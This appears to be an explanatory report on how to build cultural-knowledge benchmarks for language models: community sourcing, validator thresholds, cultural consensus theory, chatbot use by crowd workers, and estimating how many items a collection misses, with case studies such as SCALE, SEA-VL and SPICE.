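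A single answer for all of India can hide regional differences. *Common to Whom?* (2026) put 515 questions about everyday customs to people in five regions. Only 132 questions had a valid answer from every region, and all five regions agreed on only 52 of those. A test that needed one answer for the whole country could therefore use about a tenth of the questions. When asked about games at the harvest festival, for example, people in the south named the bull-taming sport of Jallikattu, while people in central India named kite flying.

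Every test has to attach its answers to some group, and the country is often a reasonable choice because school systems, laws and public holidays are largely national, and people usually know which country they come from. AlKhamissi and colleagues accept that the nation can remain useful as "one layer among many".

People within a single region of a country can also disagree about their culture. In *Common to Whom?*, people within East India reached a consensus on only 53.6% of the questions, so a single answer for the region would still hide a good deal of disagreement. Recruitment is also harder at the regional level. Myung and colleagues found annotators for most countries through Prolific, a paid research platform, but had to recruit directly for all three of their regions below the national level, West Java, Assam and Northern Nigeria.

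Dividing a population into smaller groups also quickly raises the number of answers needed. BLEnD needed at least 2,500 answers per place, five for each of 500 questions. Separating city from village and older people from younger ones would raise that to 10,000, before any division by religion or language. For most projects, it would be cheaper to recruit by country, reserve spots for the minorities and rural areas that matter most to the test, and record where each contributor grew up and when they last lived there. Later users could then regroup the answers, although in a very small community even these details might reveal who gave them.

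## How is a contribution checked when there is no reference to check it against?

A contributor who belongs to the right group can still misremember, exaggerate or make something up for the money. A researcher would normally look the claim up, but there may be no written record of it. Suppose a woman from a hill district reports a nettle soup that families there cook for new mothers. A web search finds nothing, and two of three people from elsewhere in the country have never heard of it. The results could easily be the same if the woman had invented the soup. A project that rejects whatever it can't confirm will lose much of the rare knowledge it was meant to collect.

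Most projects ask other members of the group to vote on each item, and then have to decide how many yes votes are enough.

### How many people have to say yes

Suppose three validators judge each item independently, and each wrongly accepts an invented item 10% of the time. All three reject an invented item 72.9% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so if one yes is enough for acceptance, 27.1% of invented items are accepted. If acceptance requires a majority, at least two validators must make the mistake, which happens 2.8% of the time.

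Now suppose an item is real but regional, so that 30% of validators know it and the rest vote no. The table shows the results for both kinds of item and adds a stricter rule with a panel of five.

| Yes votes needed | Inventions accepted (%) | Real regional items kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 27.1 | 65.7 |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8 | 21.6 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05 | 3.1 |

The best rule depends on what share of submissions are invented. If half are invented and the rest are regional items like the soup, 71% of the items accepted under the one-yes rule are real, compared with 89% under the majority rule. If only a tenth are invented, the figures are 96% and 99%, but the majority rule rejects two-thirds of the real items that the one-yes rule would have kept. A lenient rule therefore makes more sense for submissions from contributors the researchers trust than for a list written by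 a model.

These figures hold only if validators judge independently, which they often don't. If all three come from the same town, they may all know the soup or all not know it. If they always agree, three validators are no better than one, and both rules keep 30% of the real items and accept 10% of the invented ones.

Choosing the right validators can matter more than choosing the threshold. If 90% of people in the soup's own district know it, a majority vote of three validators from there will accept it 97% of the time and still accept only 2.8% of made-up contributions. This is another reason to record where each contributor grew up.

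### Lenient and strict panels

Stepanyan and colleagues used the one-yes rule in SCALE, their collection of cultural artifacts, for the model-written items that were least popular in web searches. Three people from each country answered yes, no or unsure when asked whether an item was part of, for example, their country's food. The researchers had a good reason to accept a single yes, which was to keep niche and regional items, but they also chose these items for checking because unpopular ones were more likely to be errors. By the reasoning above, a lenient rule should not be used on a list that probably contains many invented items.

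*CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a test covering 45 countries and regions, was much stricter. Contributors described something from daily life, such as Singaporeans reserving seats with packets of tissues. A chatbot turned the description into a multiple-choice question, which the contributor could edit, try out on a model and make harder. After the researchers removed irrelevant questions, more than 3,000 remained.

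Five people per region then answered each question. The researchers selected them by nationality and by where they had mainly lived before age 18. They could choose several answers, say no option was right, or say they knew nothing about the subject. The researchers kept a question only if at least four of the five chose the same answer, which left 1,696 questions.

The panels removed more than two questions in five. Some of these were probably wrong or unclear, but others may have been true and simply unfamiliar to two of the five panelists. Chiu and colleagues found this problem in questions about Welsh customs, which people in England may be unable to answer. They identified these questions by the many "I don't have knowledge" replies and sent them to a second panel of people living in Wales. But Prolific, the platform they recruited from, had filters detailed enough to do this only for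 the United States and the United Kingdom. For Bangladesh, it had fewer than 30 active annotators.

*XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a test of safety and cultural sensitivity, discards an item if either of two native speakers fails it on a basic check. It also illustrates a problem with Cohen's kappa, an often-reported measure of agreement that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. When nearly every answer is yes, chance agreement is very high, so kappa can fall close to zero even though the validators rarely disagree. For example, two validators who each accept 95% of items and agree on 91% would have a kappa of about 0.05. A low kappa on a list of mostly real items is therefore not good evidence that the validators were careless.

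Projects can also publish the votes and let later users choose a threshold. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether models can identify how widely a social norm applies, includes all three votes for each of its 3,323 norms and flags the 85 on which validators split two to one. But the researchers had already removed norms without a two-thirds majority, so users can make the rule stricter but not more lenient. A project looking for rare knowledge would also need to publish the rejected items.

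Validators sometimes disagree because their views differ, not because an item is rare or someone has made a mistake. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, argues that majority votes silence minority views, and AlKhamissi and colleagues object to cultural tests that treat disagreement as noise. Asking validators for their reasons helps to distinguish errors from real differences. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), people from five Arab regions rated the cultural appropriateness of models' answers from 1 to 5 and explained their ratings. Each of the 50 most disputed answers received both a 1 and a 5, almost always with a coherent reason for each. Often, one person wanted an explicitly Arab-Islamic position and another wanted an even-handed account, a disagreement that a larger panel would not have settled.

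### Cultural consensus theory: finding the answers from agreement alone

A simple vote treats all validators as equally knowledgeable. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) offered anthropologists an alternative called cultural consensus theory, which estimates both how much each person knows and what the right answers are, using only the pattern of agreement. If a group answers questions about tennis, the people who know the game will tend to agree with one another because they know the same facts, while those who don't will guess and agree less often.

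The theory assumes that the same right answers apply to everyone, that people answer independently, and that each person has a fixed competence, which is the probability of knowing the answer to any given question. In the basic version, people who don't know an answer choose at random.

Suppose two people with competences a and b answer yes-or-no questions. They both know the answer with probability ab, and then they agree. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and they agree half the time. Their rate of agreement is therefore ab + (1 − ab)/2, so ab equals twice that rate minus 1. With competences of 0.8 and 0.5, for example, ab is 0.40 and they agree on 70% of the questions.

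A researcher sees only the 70% agreement, which many other pairs of competences could also produce. Adding a third person makes the problem solvable. Suppose this person agrees with the first on 74% of questions and with the second on 65%. The products of their competences are then 0.48 and 0.30, compared with 0.40 for the first two people. The square of the first person's competence is 0.40 × 0.48 / 0.30 = 0.64, so that person's competence is 0.8. The second and third people's competences are 0.5 and 0.6. With more people there are more equations than unknowns, and software finds the best fit.

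The method then gives more weight to the answers of more competent people. Suppose someone with a competence of 0.8 says a statement is true and someone with a competence of 0.2 says it is false. If true and false were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the statement is true is now 86%.

Romney and colleagues tried this on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions about general knowledge. The estimates of the students' competence correlated at 0.93 with their competence calculated from the real answers. The method also recovered the right answer to every question but one, because most students wrongly believed that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton. The method can only find what a group believes. That is enough to establish a landmark's local name, which is whatever the neighbours call it, but not when the landmark was built.

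### When there is more than one set of answers

Researchers can test whether a group shares one set of answers. If it does, differences in members' competence should explain most of the pattern of agreement among them. Factor analysis, which breaks that pattern into underlying factors, should then find one factor several times larger than the next, and every member should score positively on it.

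Romney and colleagues ran this test on data from a Guatemalan town, where people had classified 27 diseases as contagious or not and as needing hot or cold remedies. For contagion, the first factor explained 69% of the variation and the second 8%. For remedies, the figures were 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 people scored negatively on the first factor. The researchers concluded that people in the town shared beliefs about contagion but had no coherent set of beliefs about hot and cold remedies.

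The method fails when subgroups have different right answers, because it can produce only one set of answers. If 20 people on the coast and 20 inland celebrate the new year differently, the test should show a large second factor, a sign that the researcher should analyse the two groups separately. With 37 people from the coast and 3 from inland, the group might well pass the test, and the 3 would appear to know little about their own culture. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) extends the theory to allow several sets of shared answers, but researchers would still need enough people from each subgroup to detect its set.

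Rare items are also a problem for cultural consensus theory. Someone who knows nearly all of a country's common dishes will get a high competence score, so if they say a local nettle soup isn't real, their answer will count for more than that of a cook who says it is but knows little outside her district. Romney and colleagues warn against relying heavily on the result for any one question, since that question may differ from the rest in difficulty or subject. The theory is therefore useful for finding reliable validators of widely shared knowledge, but it is a poor way to decide whether an obscure item is real.

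Asking people to predict how others will answer may work better for obscure items. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) uses these predictions and can be applied to a single question, whereas consensus models need many. Someone who knows the soup may also know that people in the capital have never heard of it, so their predicting many "no" votes would be consistent with the soup being real.

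Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) note in *Carefully Considering Culture* that research on language technology has made little use of consensus theory. They used it to compare ten models with people in ten countries who had answered the World Values Survey, a long-running study of beliefs. On some topics the models had higher competence scores than the people, but the researchers caution that this means only that the models were closer to the majority. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) applied the single-culture test to panels of four citizens simulated by a model. Every panel passed. The test requires the first factor to be 3 times as large as the second, and it was typically more than 20 times as large.

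Neither study used the theory to check contributions to a test, and the result with imaginary citizens suggests that doing so would be risky. The four citizens agreed because one model had produced all their answers. If several contributors pasted in answers from the same chatbot, they would probably get the highest competence scores in the group.

### Contributors who paste in chatbot answers

Contributors who use a language model would also bring back the circularity of a model writing its own test. The first measurements of how often crowd workers use one date from 2023. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33–46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk had used a language model to summarise texts. Later that year, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) put the share at about 30% for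 a similar task. Asking workers not to use a model and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the share by about half. Chatbots are particularly good at summarising, so these figures are weak evidence of how often workers use them for other tasks.

More recent estimates vary widely by platform. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 Americans about drones and privacy in mid-2025. They found signs of AI use in under 10% of responses from Prolific and over 80% of those from Mechanical Turk.

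The best evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which observed AI use directly by matching the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 of their submissions. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, it had contributed to only 1% of submissions, and 5% of workers accounted for 64% of those submissions. Since many workers use it occasionally but few use it often, this helps explain why surveys of workers give much higher figures. In one survey cited in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026), 34% of participants said they had used a language model for open-ended questions.

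AI use in community sourcing is probably higher than 1%. Sehgal and colleagues found that it was more common in longer and better-paid tasks, and writing original questions about one's culture takes longer than most surveys. They also couldn't see whether workers used other chatbots. All the workers lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, whereas many contributors to cultural tests write in a second language and so have more reason to seek help.

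Contributions written by a language model can't be detected reliably. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers through crowdsourcing, 44 had noticed text written by a language model. They mostly relied on an AI-like style and unusually fast completion, and only five had used detection software. Such software is designed for long texts, while contributions to a cultural test are often a sentence or two. Xu and Malkin had more success recording keystrokes and pasted text, with the participants' knowledge. But you can't tell from a record of pasting whether a chatbot supplied the content or only corrected the contributor's English. This difference matters for local knowledge because a corrected description of a local soup is still evidence that people cook it, though it may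 no longer sound like the person who gave it.

Prevention has had mixed results. Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI and found no sign that any of them had, but AI use there was already so rare that this is weak evidence that asking works. When they disabled copy and paste on Mechanical Turk, the quality of the data fell. Payment does not discourage AI use either. Workers in the study by Sehgal and colleagues were paid for 99.6% of the submissions that ChatGPT had contributed to, including all 60 decided cases in which the instructions clearly prohibited AI. Withholding payment would be harsh when the evidence is so uncertain, especially for people who only sought help with a foreign language. Letting people answer in their own language, preferably aloud, would remove much of the reason to use a chatbot.

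Projects also need to check whether their validators use AI. About half of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or short exact answers, which Prolific's detection tool does not cover. A validator who has never heard of the nettle soup might ask a chatbot whether it exists, and the chatbot's answer would then influence what goes into a test of what chatbots don't know.

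### Invented, copied, outdated or stereotyped

Even honest and careful validators miss some problems, because an item can be real and still be unsuitable for a test. Stepanyan and colleagues asked validators whether an item is part of their country's culture. Someone could truthfully say yes to a hat that people stopped wearing in 1950, or to one that only performers for tourists wear. More specific questions would help separate these cases.

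| Problem | Likely vote by members | What to ask or check |
|---|---|---|
| Invented item | Mostly no, unless it sounds plausible | Where have you seen it, and who makes or does it? |
| Item copied from the web or a chatbot | Yes, if it is real | Does it appear online, or in similar words in other contributions? |
| Real but outdated practice | Yes from older people, no from younger ones | When did you last see it? |
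| Stereotype | Divided, though outsiders often say yes | How many people you know do this? |

Researchers should remove invented items, but they can keep an outdated practice if they state in the question when people followed it. A copied item may be accurate, and a contributor may know from experience something that is also online, but such items add little to a test of undocumented knowledge. Stereotypes are the hardest to handle because many contain some truth. Some people do wear the costume or eat the dish, so researchers have to specify who does and on what occasions, instead of presenting it as what everyone in the country does.

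## How is community sourcing combined with automated collection, and what does scale cost?

Asking people is slow and expensive, so large projects usually collect what they can automatically and ask people for some of the rest. Stepanyan and colleagues, at Google Research and Columbia University, built SCALE this way. It covers 29 countries and seven topics: cuisine, clothing, holidays and festivals, landmarks, historical events, sportspeople and sports teams.

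### Collecting items from Wikidata

Wikidata labels each entry with the kind of thing it is, and SCALE's program collected entries with certain labels. For landmarks it accepted nearly 40 labels, including lighthouse, nightclub and triumphal arch. For holidays and festivals it accepted only three: holiday, public holiday and federal holiday. So the program would skip a village procession unless someone had also labelled it a holiday.

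Landmarks and historical events made up about 90% of the items collected, and the other five topics made up the rest. Stepanyan and colleagues attribute this to how well documented those two topics are, though the choice of labels may also have contributed. They ran the extraction in English because Wikidata has the most material in English, whatever the country. Adding a country required few extra resources, so they could cover all 29.

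### Asking a model for 300 more

The researchers then gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, the Wikidata items for one country and topic, such as German clothing, and asked for 30 others. They added the answers to the list of items to avoid and asked again, ten times in all. This produced up to 300 new candidates for each combination of country and topic.

Checking every item would have been expensive, so the researchers ranked each list by web search popularity and sent only the least popular 30% to validators. Three people judged each of these items under the one-yes rule. The table shows the maximum work this could involve.

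| | One country and topic | All 203 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the model | 300 | 60,900 |
| Candidates checked | 90 | 18,270 |
| Judgments, at three per candidate | 270 | 54,810 |
| Candidates accepted unchecked | 210 | 42,630 |

Checking everything would have taken 900 judgments per list instead of 270. The saving depends on assuming that popular items are probably correct. That is reasonable for invented names, which few web pages will mention, but not for real things that the model has assigned to the wrong country. If Gemini had listed pizza as a traditional German dish, pizza's popularity would have kept validators from checking it.

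Stepanyan and colleagues acknowledge that the unchecked 70% may contain errors. They could have estimated the error rate across the whole collection fairly well by checking five randomly chosen popular items from each list. This would have added 3,045 judgments, an increase of less than 6%.

### Asking people in nine countries

For the last step, the researchers asked people in Brazil, Germany, Ghana, India, Indonesia, Japan, Mexico, the United Arab Emirates and the United States about cuisine, clothing, and holidays and festivals. They chose these topics because databases had little on them. Food and clothing also vary by region and change quickly, so even a good database soon becomes incomplete. People would have had less to add on landmarks, which Wikidata already covered well.

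The researchers limited community sourcing to nine countries because it took so many resources. It covered 27 of the 203 combinations of country and topic, or 13%, and added roughly 200 new items "per concept for the targeted countries". This wording, unchanged from the preprint, has two possible meanings. If each country supplied about 200 items per topic, people added about 5,400 items in total, and each list gained two-thirds as many items as the model's 300 candidates. If 200 is the total per topic for all nine countries, they added about 600 items, or 22 per country and topic. The paper doesn't clarify which is right. It also omits the number of contributors and the hours they worked, so readers can't calculate how much work each community-sourced item took.

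Stepanyan and colleagues' choice of countries is harder to defend than their choice of topics. They wanted a spread of regions, language families and levels of online documentation, which helps show that a method works in different places. But as a result, they asked people in Germany, Japan and the United States while relying on Wikidata and a model for Ethiopia, Morocco, Nigeria and South Africa. If they had chosen countries the way they chose topics, they would have started with the ones the databases covered least.

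Covering many countries also made the collection coarser. SCALE assigns each country one main language, such as Hindi for India and English for Nigeria, and the researchers acknowledge that this misses much of both countries' linguistic diversity. Starting in English has some advantages, since *LLMs as Cultural Archives* found that models gave better cultural knowledge in English even about cultures that mainly use another language. But the results then need careful translation. For example, "kimono" should stay "kimono" in English rather than become "dress". The researchers paid human translators for topics where this kind of mistake was likely.

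### What SCALE's demonstration measured

To show what the collection could do, Stepanyan and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o five open questions on each topic, such as what dishes to recommend to a friend who is a chef. None of the questions named a country. The team then used SCALE to identify which countries' artifacts appeared in the answers. The whole test cost less than $150. The table shows, for each of eight countries, the share of answers that included something from that country, averaged over the seven topics.

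| Country | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Did SCALE ask people there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.63 | 0.53 | Yes |
| Argentina | 0.37 | 0.38 | No |
| Germany | 0.35 | 0.35 | Yes |
| India | 0.33 | 0.39 | Yes |
| Ghana | 0.09 | 0.14 | Yes |
| Indonesia | 0.06 | 0.07 | Yes |
| Nigeria | 0.03 | 0.05 | No |
| Armenia | 0.03 | 0.04 | No |

Newer models have replaced both, but the gap between the United States and Nigeria is too large to be explained by a few unusual questions. Smaller differences are weaker evidence. Armenia scored 0.2 on cuisine with Gemini and zero on every other topic, which could happen if every answer to one of the five food questions mentioned an Armenian food and no other answer did. Some questions were also poorly suited to drawing out cultural knowledge. One asked which accessories suit a minimalist style, and Gemini's answers about clothing scored zero even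 for the United States.

These results don't show what the community-sourced items contributed, because the researchers matched the answers against the whole collection and did not report scores with and without those items. Four of the seven topics had no community-sourced items. Answers to open questions also tend to mention famous things. A model recommending dishes to a chef is unlikely to name a soup known in one district, so adding that soup to the list would rarely change a score.

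A thin list can also lower a country's score even when the model mentions the country's food, because a dish counts for Nigeria only if SCALE includes it under Nigeria. Indonesia's scores were nearly as low even though people there had contributed items, which suggests that thin lists aren't the main explanation.

Researchers could have used SCALE for a more direct test by asking a model about each item by name and comparing its answers on items from Wikidata, Gemini and people. In *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI*, Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026), several of whom also co-wrote SCALE, recommend the same three sources in the same order. They argue that items from communities are especially revealing because models fall back on stereotypes or Western defaults when handling them. That is plausible, but SCALE's demonstration doesn't test it.

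### How much harder are the items that people supply?

Ziems, Held and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Culture Cartography*, a study of Nigeria and Indonesia. They recruited 9 Nigerians and 19 Indonesians through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and collected answers to cultural questions in three ways.

For one set, GPT-3.5 answered fixed questions about how people behave, participants scored its answers, and the researchers kept the better ones. For another, participants read the model's answers to the same questions and added up to four of their own. They were encouraged to think of local examples that an AI would not know. The last set came from a tool that used a model to suggest questions and answers, highlighted the model's low-confidence answers, and let people change any of it. When someone edited a question, the model wrote new follow-ups to match.

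If the tool asks a Muslim woman in Java about Christmas gifts, she can change the question to ask about Idul Fitri, the festival at the end of Ramadan. She can then explain *salam tempel*, the custom in which older relatives give children small sums of money, usually new banknotes in envelopes. If the question were fixed, she would have to answer about a holiday she doesn't celebrate.

The researchers then tested how many of the answers other models could produce. They used recall at 100, which normally counts an item if it appears anywhere among a model's first 100 answers. The table gives the results for two of the models.

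| Source of the answers | DeepSeek R1, Indonesia (%) | DeepSeek R1, Nigeria (%) | GPT-4o, Indonesia (%) | GPT-4o, Nigeria (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, with human approval | 100 | 98 | 87 | 86 |
| People, fixed questions | 91 | 92 | 75 | 83 |
| People, questions they could change | 85 | 82 | 66 | 70 |

The top row measures the circularity of letting a model write the test. Participants rated GPT-3.5's answers about 2.5 out of 3 on average, so most were good, but the answers were almost useless for finding what DeepSeek R1, a much stronger model, did not know.

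The people's own answers were harder, but the strong model still produced more than four-fifths of them, so community sourcing doesn't guarantee items that models lack. The participants were online freelancers, and those in Nigeria wrote in English, so much of what they knew may have appeared somewhere on the web. A hundred answers also give a model many chances to produce a match. Even so, Ziems and colleagues found that models with web search recalled the freely written answers no better than models without it, which suggests that the missing items were not easy to find online.

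Letting people change the questions lowered the models' scores by another 6 to 13 points. Some of that drop may be due to subject matter, since the fixed questions covered only norms of behaviour and the free ones could cover anything. But people are given control largely so that they can raise subjects outsiders would not have thought of. This way of combining community sourcing with automated collection also takes less work than SCALE's, because the model does the typing and suggests lines of questioning while a person is still there to redirect it.

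*Can LLM Generate Culturally Relevant Commonsense QA Data?* (2024), an earlier project on Indonesian and Sundanese, had native speakers and a model separately write questions from the same list of categories and concepts. This design would help separate the effect of subject matter.

### SEA-VL: 85 days of photographs or four days of crawling

In *Crowdsource, Crawl, or Generate?*, Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues (2025) compared the cost of collecting photographs from people with the cost of automation. They were building SEA-VL, a collection of captioned images of life in 11 Southeast Asian countries.

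Contributors submitted photographs they owned, with captions in English and their native language. At least two people checked each image for quality, cultural relevance and caption accuracy, and a third joined when they disagreed too much. Each image had an average of 2.6 validators, so the 8,018 accepted photographs required about 21,000 judgments.

For the automated version, a program compared 1.28 billion web images with reference pictures from two earlier Southeast Asian collections. It kept the about 1.72 million that looked similar enough, then removed near-duplicates. The researchers also used four image generators to make pictures of local dishes, landmarks and traditions.

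| | Contributors' photographs | Web images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection time | 85 days | 4 days | Not reported |
| Images kept | 8,018 | About 1.27 million | None |
| Culturally relevant | 100% of those kept | About 85% of those kept | 9–22% of those generated |
| Caption correctness, out of 3 | 2.94 | 2.42 | None |

The project kept about 94 contributed photographs a day, compared with about 320,000 web images. This comparison leaves out money and the value of contributors' time, which they gave in return for points towards co-authorship. Even with a large allowance for these omissions, crawling was far cheaper per image.

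If the 85% figure holds for the whole collection, about 190,000 of the web images are irrelevant, almost 24 times the number of photographs that people contributed. A developer training a model can probably tolerate that, but a test in which 15% of the pictures don't belong would give misleading scores. Checking all the web images as carefully as the contributed ones would take about 3.3 million judgments, which would remove most of the saving. A test builder could still save a good deal by checking and using only a few thousand.

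The researchers also accepted lower accuracy for speed when removing duplicate images. The most accurate program they tried was correct for about 59% of the image pairs it scored as most alike, and it processed about four images a second. They chose one that was correct about 49% of the time but processed about 22 a second, which cuts the time for 1.72 million images from five days to about 22 hours. If the faster program was wrong that often across the whole collection, it discarded many pictures that were merely similar, such as two villages' versions of the same dish.

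Image generation failed entirely. The generators often drew distinct noodle dishes, such as pho and mee goreng, as the same generic noodle soup, or sometimes as something closer to pasta. The models dated from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may well do better. A generated picture would still be poor evidence of how people cook a dish, because it can only reflect the images the generator was trained on.

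Cahyawijaya and colleagues recommend crawling for large training sets and crowdsourcing for difficult tests. This is sensible advice, but relevance alone doesn't show that crowdsourcing produces difficult tests. A photograph of Angkor Wat is relevant to Cambodia but would be an easy test item. To show that crowdsourced photographs make harder tests, the researchers would have had to test models on both sets or count how many of the things in those photographs were missing from the crawl.

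There are two reasons to expect a difference. The crawler looked for images similar to those earlier projects had collected, so it was more likely to find another temple than a kind of object nobody had photographed for a dataset. Neither reference collection covered Brunei, Myanmar or Timor-Leste, so the filter had no examples from those countries.

Crowdsourcing did little to fill this gap. Indonesia supplied 3,242 of the accepted photographs and Singapore 1,542, together 60% of the total, while Timor-Leste supplied 12, too few to represent a country. The researchers had recruited through social media, mailing lists and their own contacts, and more photographs came from large or well-connected countries. They suggest paying for representatives in each country who could travel beyond the cities, which would make each photograph more expensive.

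### When each method is worth its price

A builder who wants to find out what models don't know should compare the cost per item that a model misses, since the items it already knows reveal little. Results from Ziems and colleagues allow a rough comparison. For Indonesia, GPT-4o missed 13% of the approved model-written answers and 34% of the answers that people wrote to questions they could change, so it was worth paying up to 2.6 times as much for a human-written answer. For DeepSeek R1 in Nigeria, the shares were 2% and 18%, so a human-written answer was worth nine times as much. R1 missed essentially none of the model-written answers for Indonesia, so paying for more of them would have revealed almost no gaps in its knowledge.

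These ratios come from two countries and a small group of participants, but the direction is plausible. A stronger model learns the widely documented items first, so cheap items lose their value faster than expensive ones. Expensive items lose value too. R1 missed only 15% to 18% of the freely written answers, so a builder needed six or seven to find one that R1 missed, compared with about three for GPT-4o. The number is probably higher for today's models, which is a reason to spend the money on people likely to know something undocumented, even if they are harder to recruit.

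Wikidata is worth using for landmarks, historical events and other stable, well-documented subjects, especially when a project needs the same kind of item for many countries. It was also enough to reveal large imbalances in which countries a model mentions by default, since that test mostly depends on well-known things. Model-written lists are useful as drafts for people to correct or as a record of what not to ask for again, but they should contribute very little to the final score. Crawling is the best choice for training data, where volume matters more than the occasional irrelevant picture.

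Community sourcing is worth its price mainly for subjects such as food, dress and local customs in places with little online documentation. It costs less over time if the project stores the results as named artifacts as well as finished questions. Dev and colleagues recommend keeping the collection separate from the tests so that researchers can write new questions without returning to the community each time. With a fixed budget, asking people in Nigeria about all seven of SCALE's topics would be better than asking people in Germany about three.

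## How much local knowledge does a collection miss?

To decide where to ask next, the builders of a collection need some idea of what it still lacks. Coverage can mean three different things, though researchers often describe it by counting the countries or languages in a dataset.

| Meaning of coverage | A question it answers |
|---|---|
| Places and languages | Does the collection include Nigeria, and does it include Hausa? |
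| Kinds of knowledge | Does it ask about Nigerian food and funerals, or only about founding dates? |
| Items within a kind | How many of the soups that Nigerians cook are on its list? |

A collection can do well on one of these and badly on another. SimpleQA, for example, has many questions about Colombia, but nearly all are about when a municipality was founded. *Whose Facts Count?* argues that adding more countries would not solve this, because every SimpleQA question must have a single indisputable answer that a written source can confirm. The founding year of Sonsón, a Colombian municipality, fits this rule much more easily than residents' accounts of what happened there before the municipality existed. Adding languages doesn't solve the problem either. The paper cites a finding that 84.9% of the geography questions in Global MMLU, a general-knowledge test translated into many languages,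 are about North America or Europe.

*CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 320 papers that present cultural datasets and found that researchers rely more on coarse proxies for culture than on social science frameworks. Proxies such as countries and languages are easy to count, but using them equates borders with cultures and doesn't help dataset builders decide which kinds of knowledge to look for. A framework could supply a checklist of headings such as kinship, work and illness. It couldn't list every individual item to collect under those headings, because a complete list would already be the finished collection.

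### SPICE: an open survey against closed lists

The best comparison of how many items different methods find comes from SPICE, a collection of stereotypes in Indian society. Researchers use such collections to check whether a model repeats stereotypes, and they can't check for stereotypes they don't know about. Dev, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Building Socio-culturally Inclusive Stereotype Resources with Community Engagement*, started from two earlier collections. For one, researchers paired every identity on one list with every attribute on another, and Indian annotators marked which pairs were stereotypes. For the other, a language model proposed the pairs and people checked them. In both, people could judge only the pairs they were shown.

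For SPICE, researchers surveyed students in northern, eastern, western and southern India about the stereotypes they knew, sending 100 surveys to an urban university and 100 to a suburban one in each region. They chose public universities because admission quotas there bring in students from different castes and income groups. Each student received 1,000 rupees for about half an hour's work and wrote 5 to 15 stereotypes in English, naming the group and what people say about it. The researchers did not ask whether the students believed the stereotypes. After removing responses that mostly repeated the examples or contained random typing, they had 655 valid responses.

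These contained over 2,000 stereotypes. The two earlier collections together covered 27 identity terms, and SPICE added about 500 more. The earlier collections had 33 stereotypes about 17 identities based on Indian states, and SPICE added over 140 more for the same identities.

The figure of 500 probably overstates the advantage of asking open-ended questions. The word-list project focused on categories such as region and religion, so it would not have found stereotypes about professions or disability. The number of identity terms also depends on how the researchers merged them. They combined "Punjabi" with "Punjabis" but kept "female", "woman" and "girl" separate.

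The comparison for the 17 state identities is fairer because the methods covered the same groups. But annotators had confirmed the earlier stereotypes, whereas SPICE kept entries that only one student had submitted. Some of the 140 may be one person's opinion rather than a widely known stereotype. Even if half were single opinions, the survey would have found twice as many stereotypes as the two earlier methods combined.

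Adding SPICE's regional stereotypes to the earlier ones also changed test results. The researchers tested whether models would infer "The alcoholic person bought a cake" from sentences such as "The Punjabi person bought a cake". The inference is invalid, so a model that makes it is relying on a stereotype. With the additions, the share of such errors rose for all four models, for example from 7.5% to 16.0% for XLNet. All four are old and small by current standards, and the researchers drew only on the 500 stereotypes that students submitted most often. The result shows that the closed lists had missed some fairly common stereotypes, but the test didn't cover rare ones.

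### What more students would not have added

SPICE's sample was narrow, with 92.5% of the students aged 18 to 24. An older person might know stereotypes about castes or trades that students no longer hear, and surveying more students would be a poor way to find them. The researchers acknowledge this limit, and also that they used English and had no survey sites in the north-east. People elsewhere supplied stereotypes about north-easterners, such as calling them Chinese, but SPICE includes little of what people in the north-east say about others.

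Where the researchers asked also affected what they found. All 24 students who described Gujaratis as business people were in western India. Only two students associated the Mangala caste with barbers, both at the suburban university in the south. Without that university, SPICE would not have included this stereotype.

*SAFARI* (Verma, Ammah and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar collection with a broader sample in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. The team's partners interviewed 410 people by phone, aged 18 to over 65, in the language each preferred, with quotas for the main ethnic groups. The Swahili part of the collection shares only 4 identity terms with an earlier multilingual set and adds 168 new ones. Verma and colleagues still warn that the collection is not exhaustive and that they may have missed people in remote areas without phones.

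### Estimating how many items nobody has named

Ecologists have a similar problem when they trap butterflies and want to know how many species they haven't caught. They can learn something about the missing species from the rare ones. If they have caught many species only once, there are probably others they happened not to catch. If they have caught nearly every species several times, few are likely to be missing.

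The same reasoning works for free lists, with dishes in place of species and mentions in place of butterflies. A widely used formula by the statistician Anne Chao gives a minimum for the total number of items:

minimum total = S + f1² / (2 × f2)

Here S is the number of different items people have named, f1 is the number that were named once, and f2 is the number that were named twice.

Suppose 60 people each name ten local dishes. They name 200 different dishes, of which 120 come up once and 40 come up twice. The formula adds 120² / 80 = 180 dishes, so there are at least 380, and the collection contains at most 53% of them.

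The formula comes from a simple model. Suppose people mention each of N dishes λ times on average, at random. About Ne^(−λ) dishes then get no mentions, Nλe^(−λ) get one, and N(λ²/2)e^(−λ) get two. Squaring the number with one mention and dividing by twice the number with two gives Ne^(−λ), which is the number with none.

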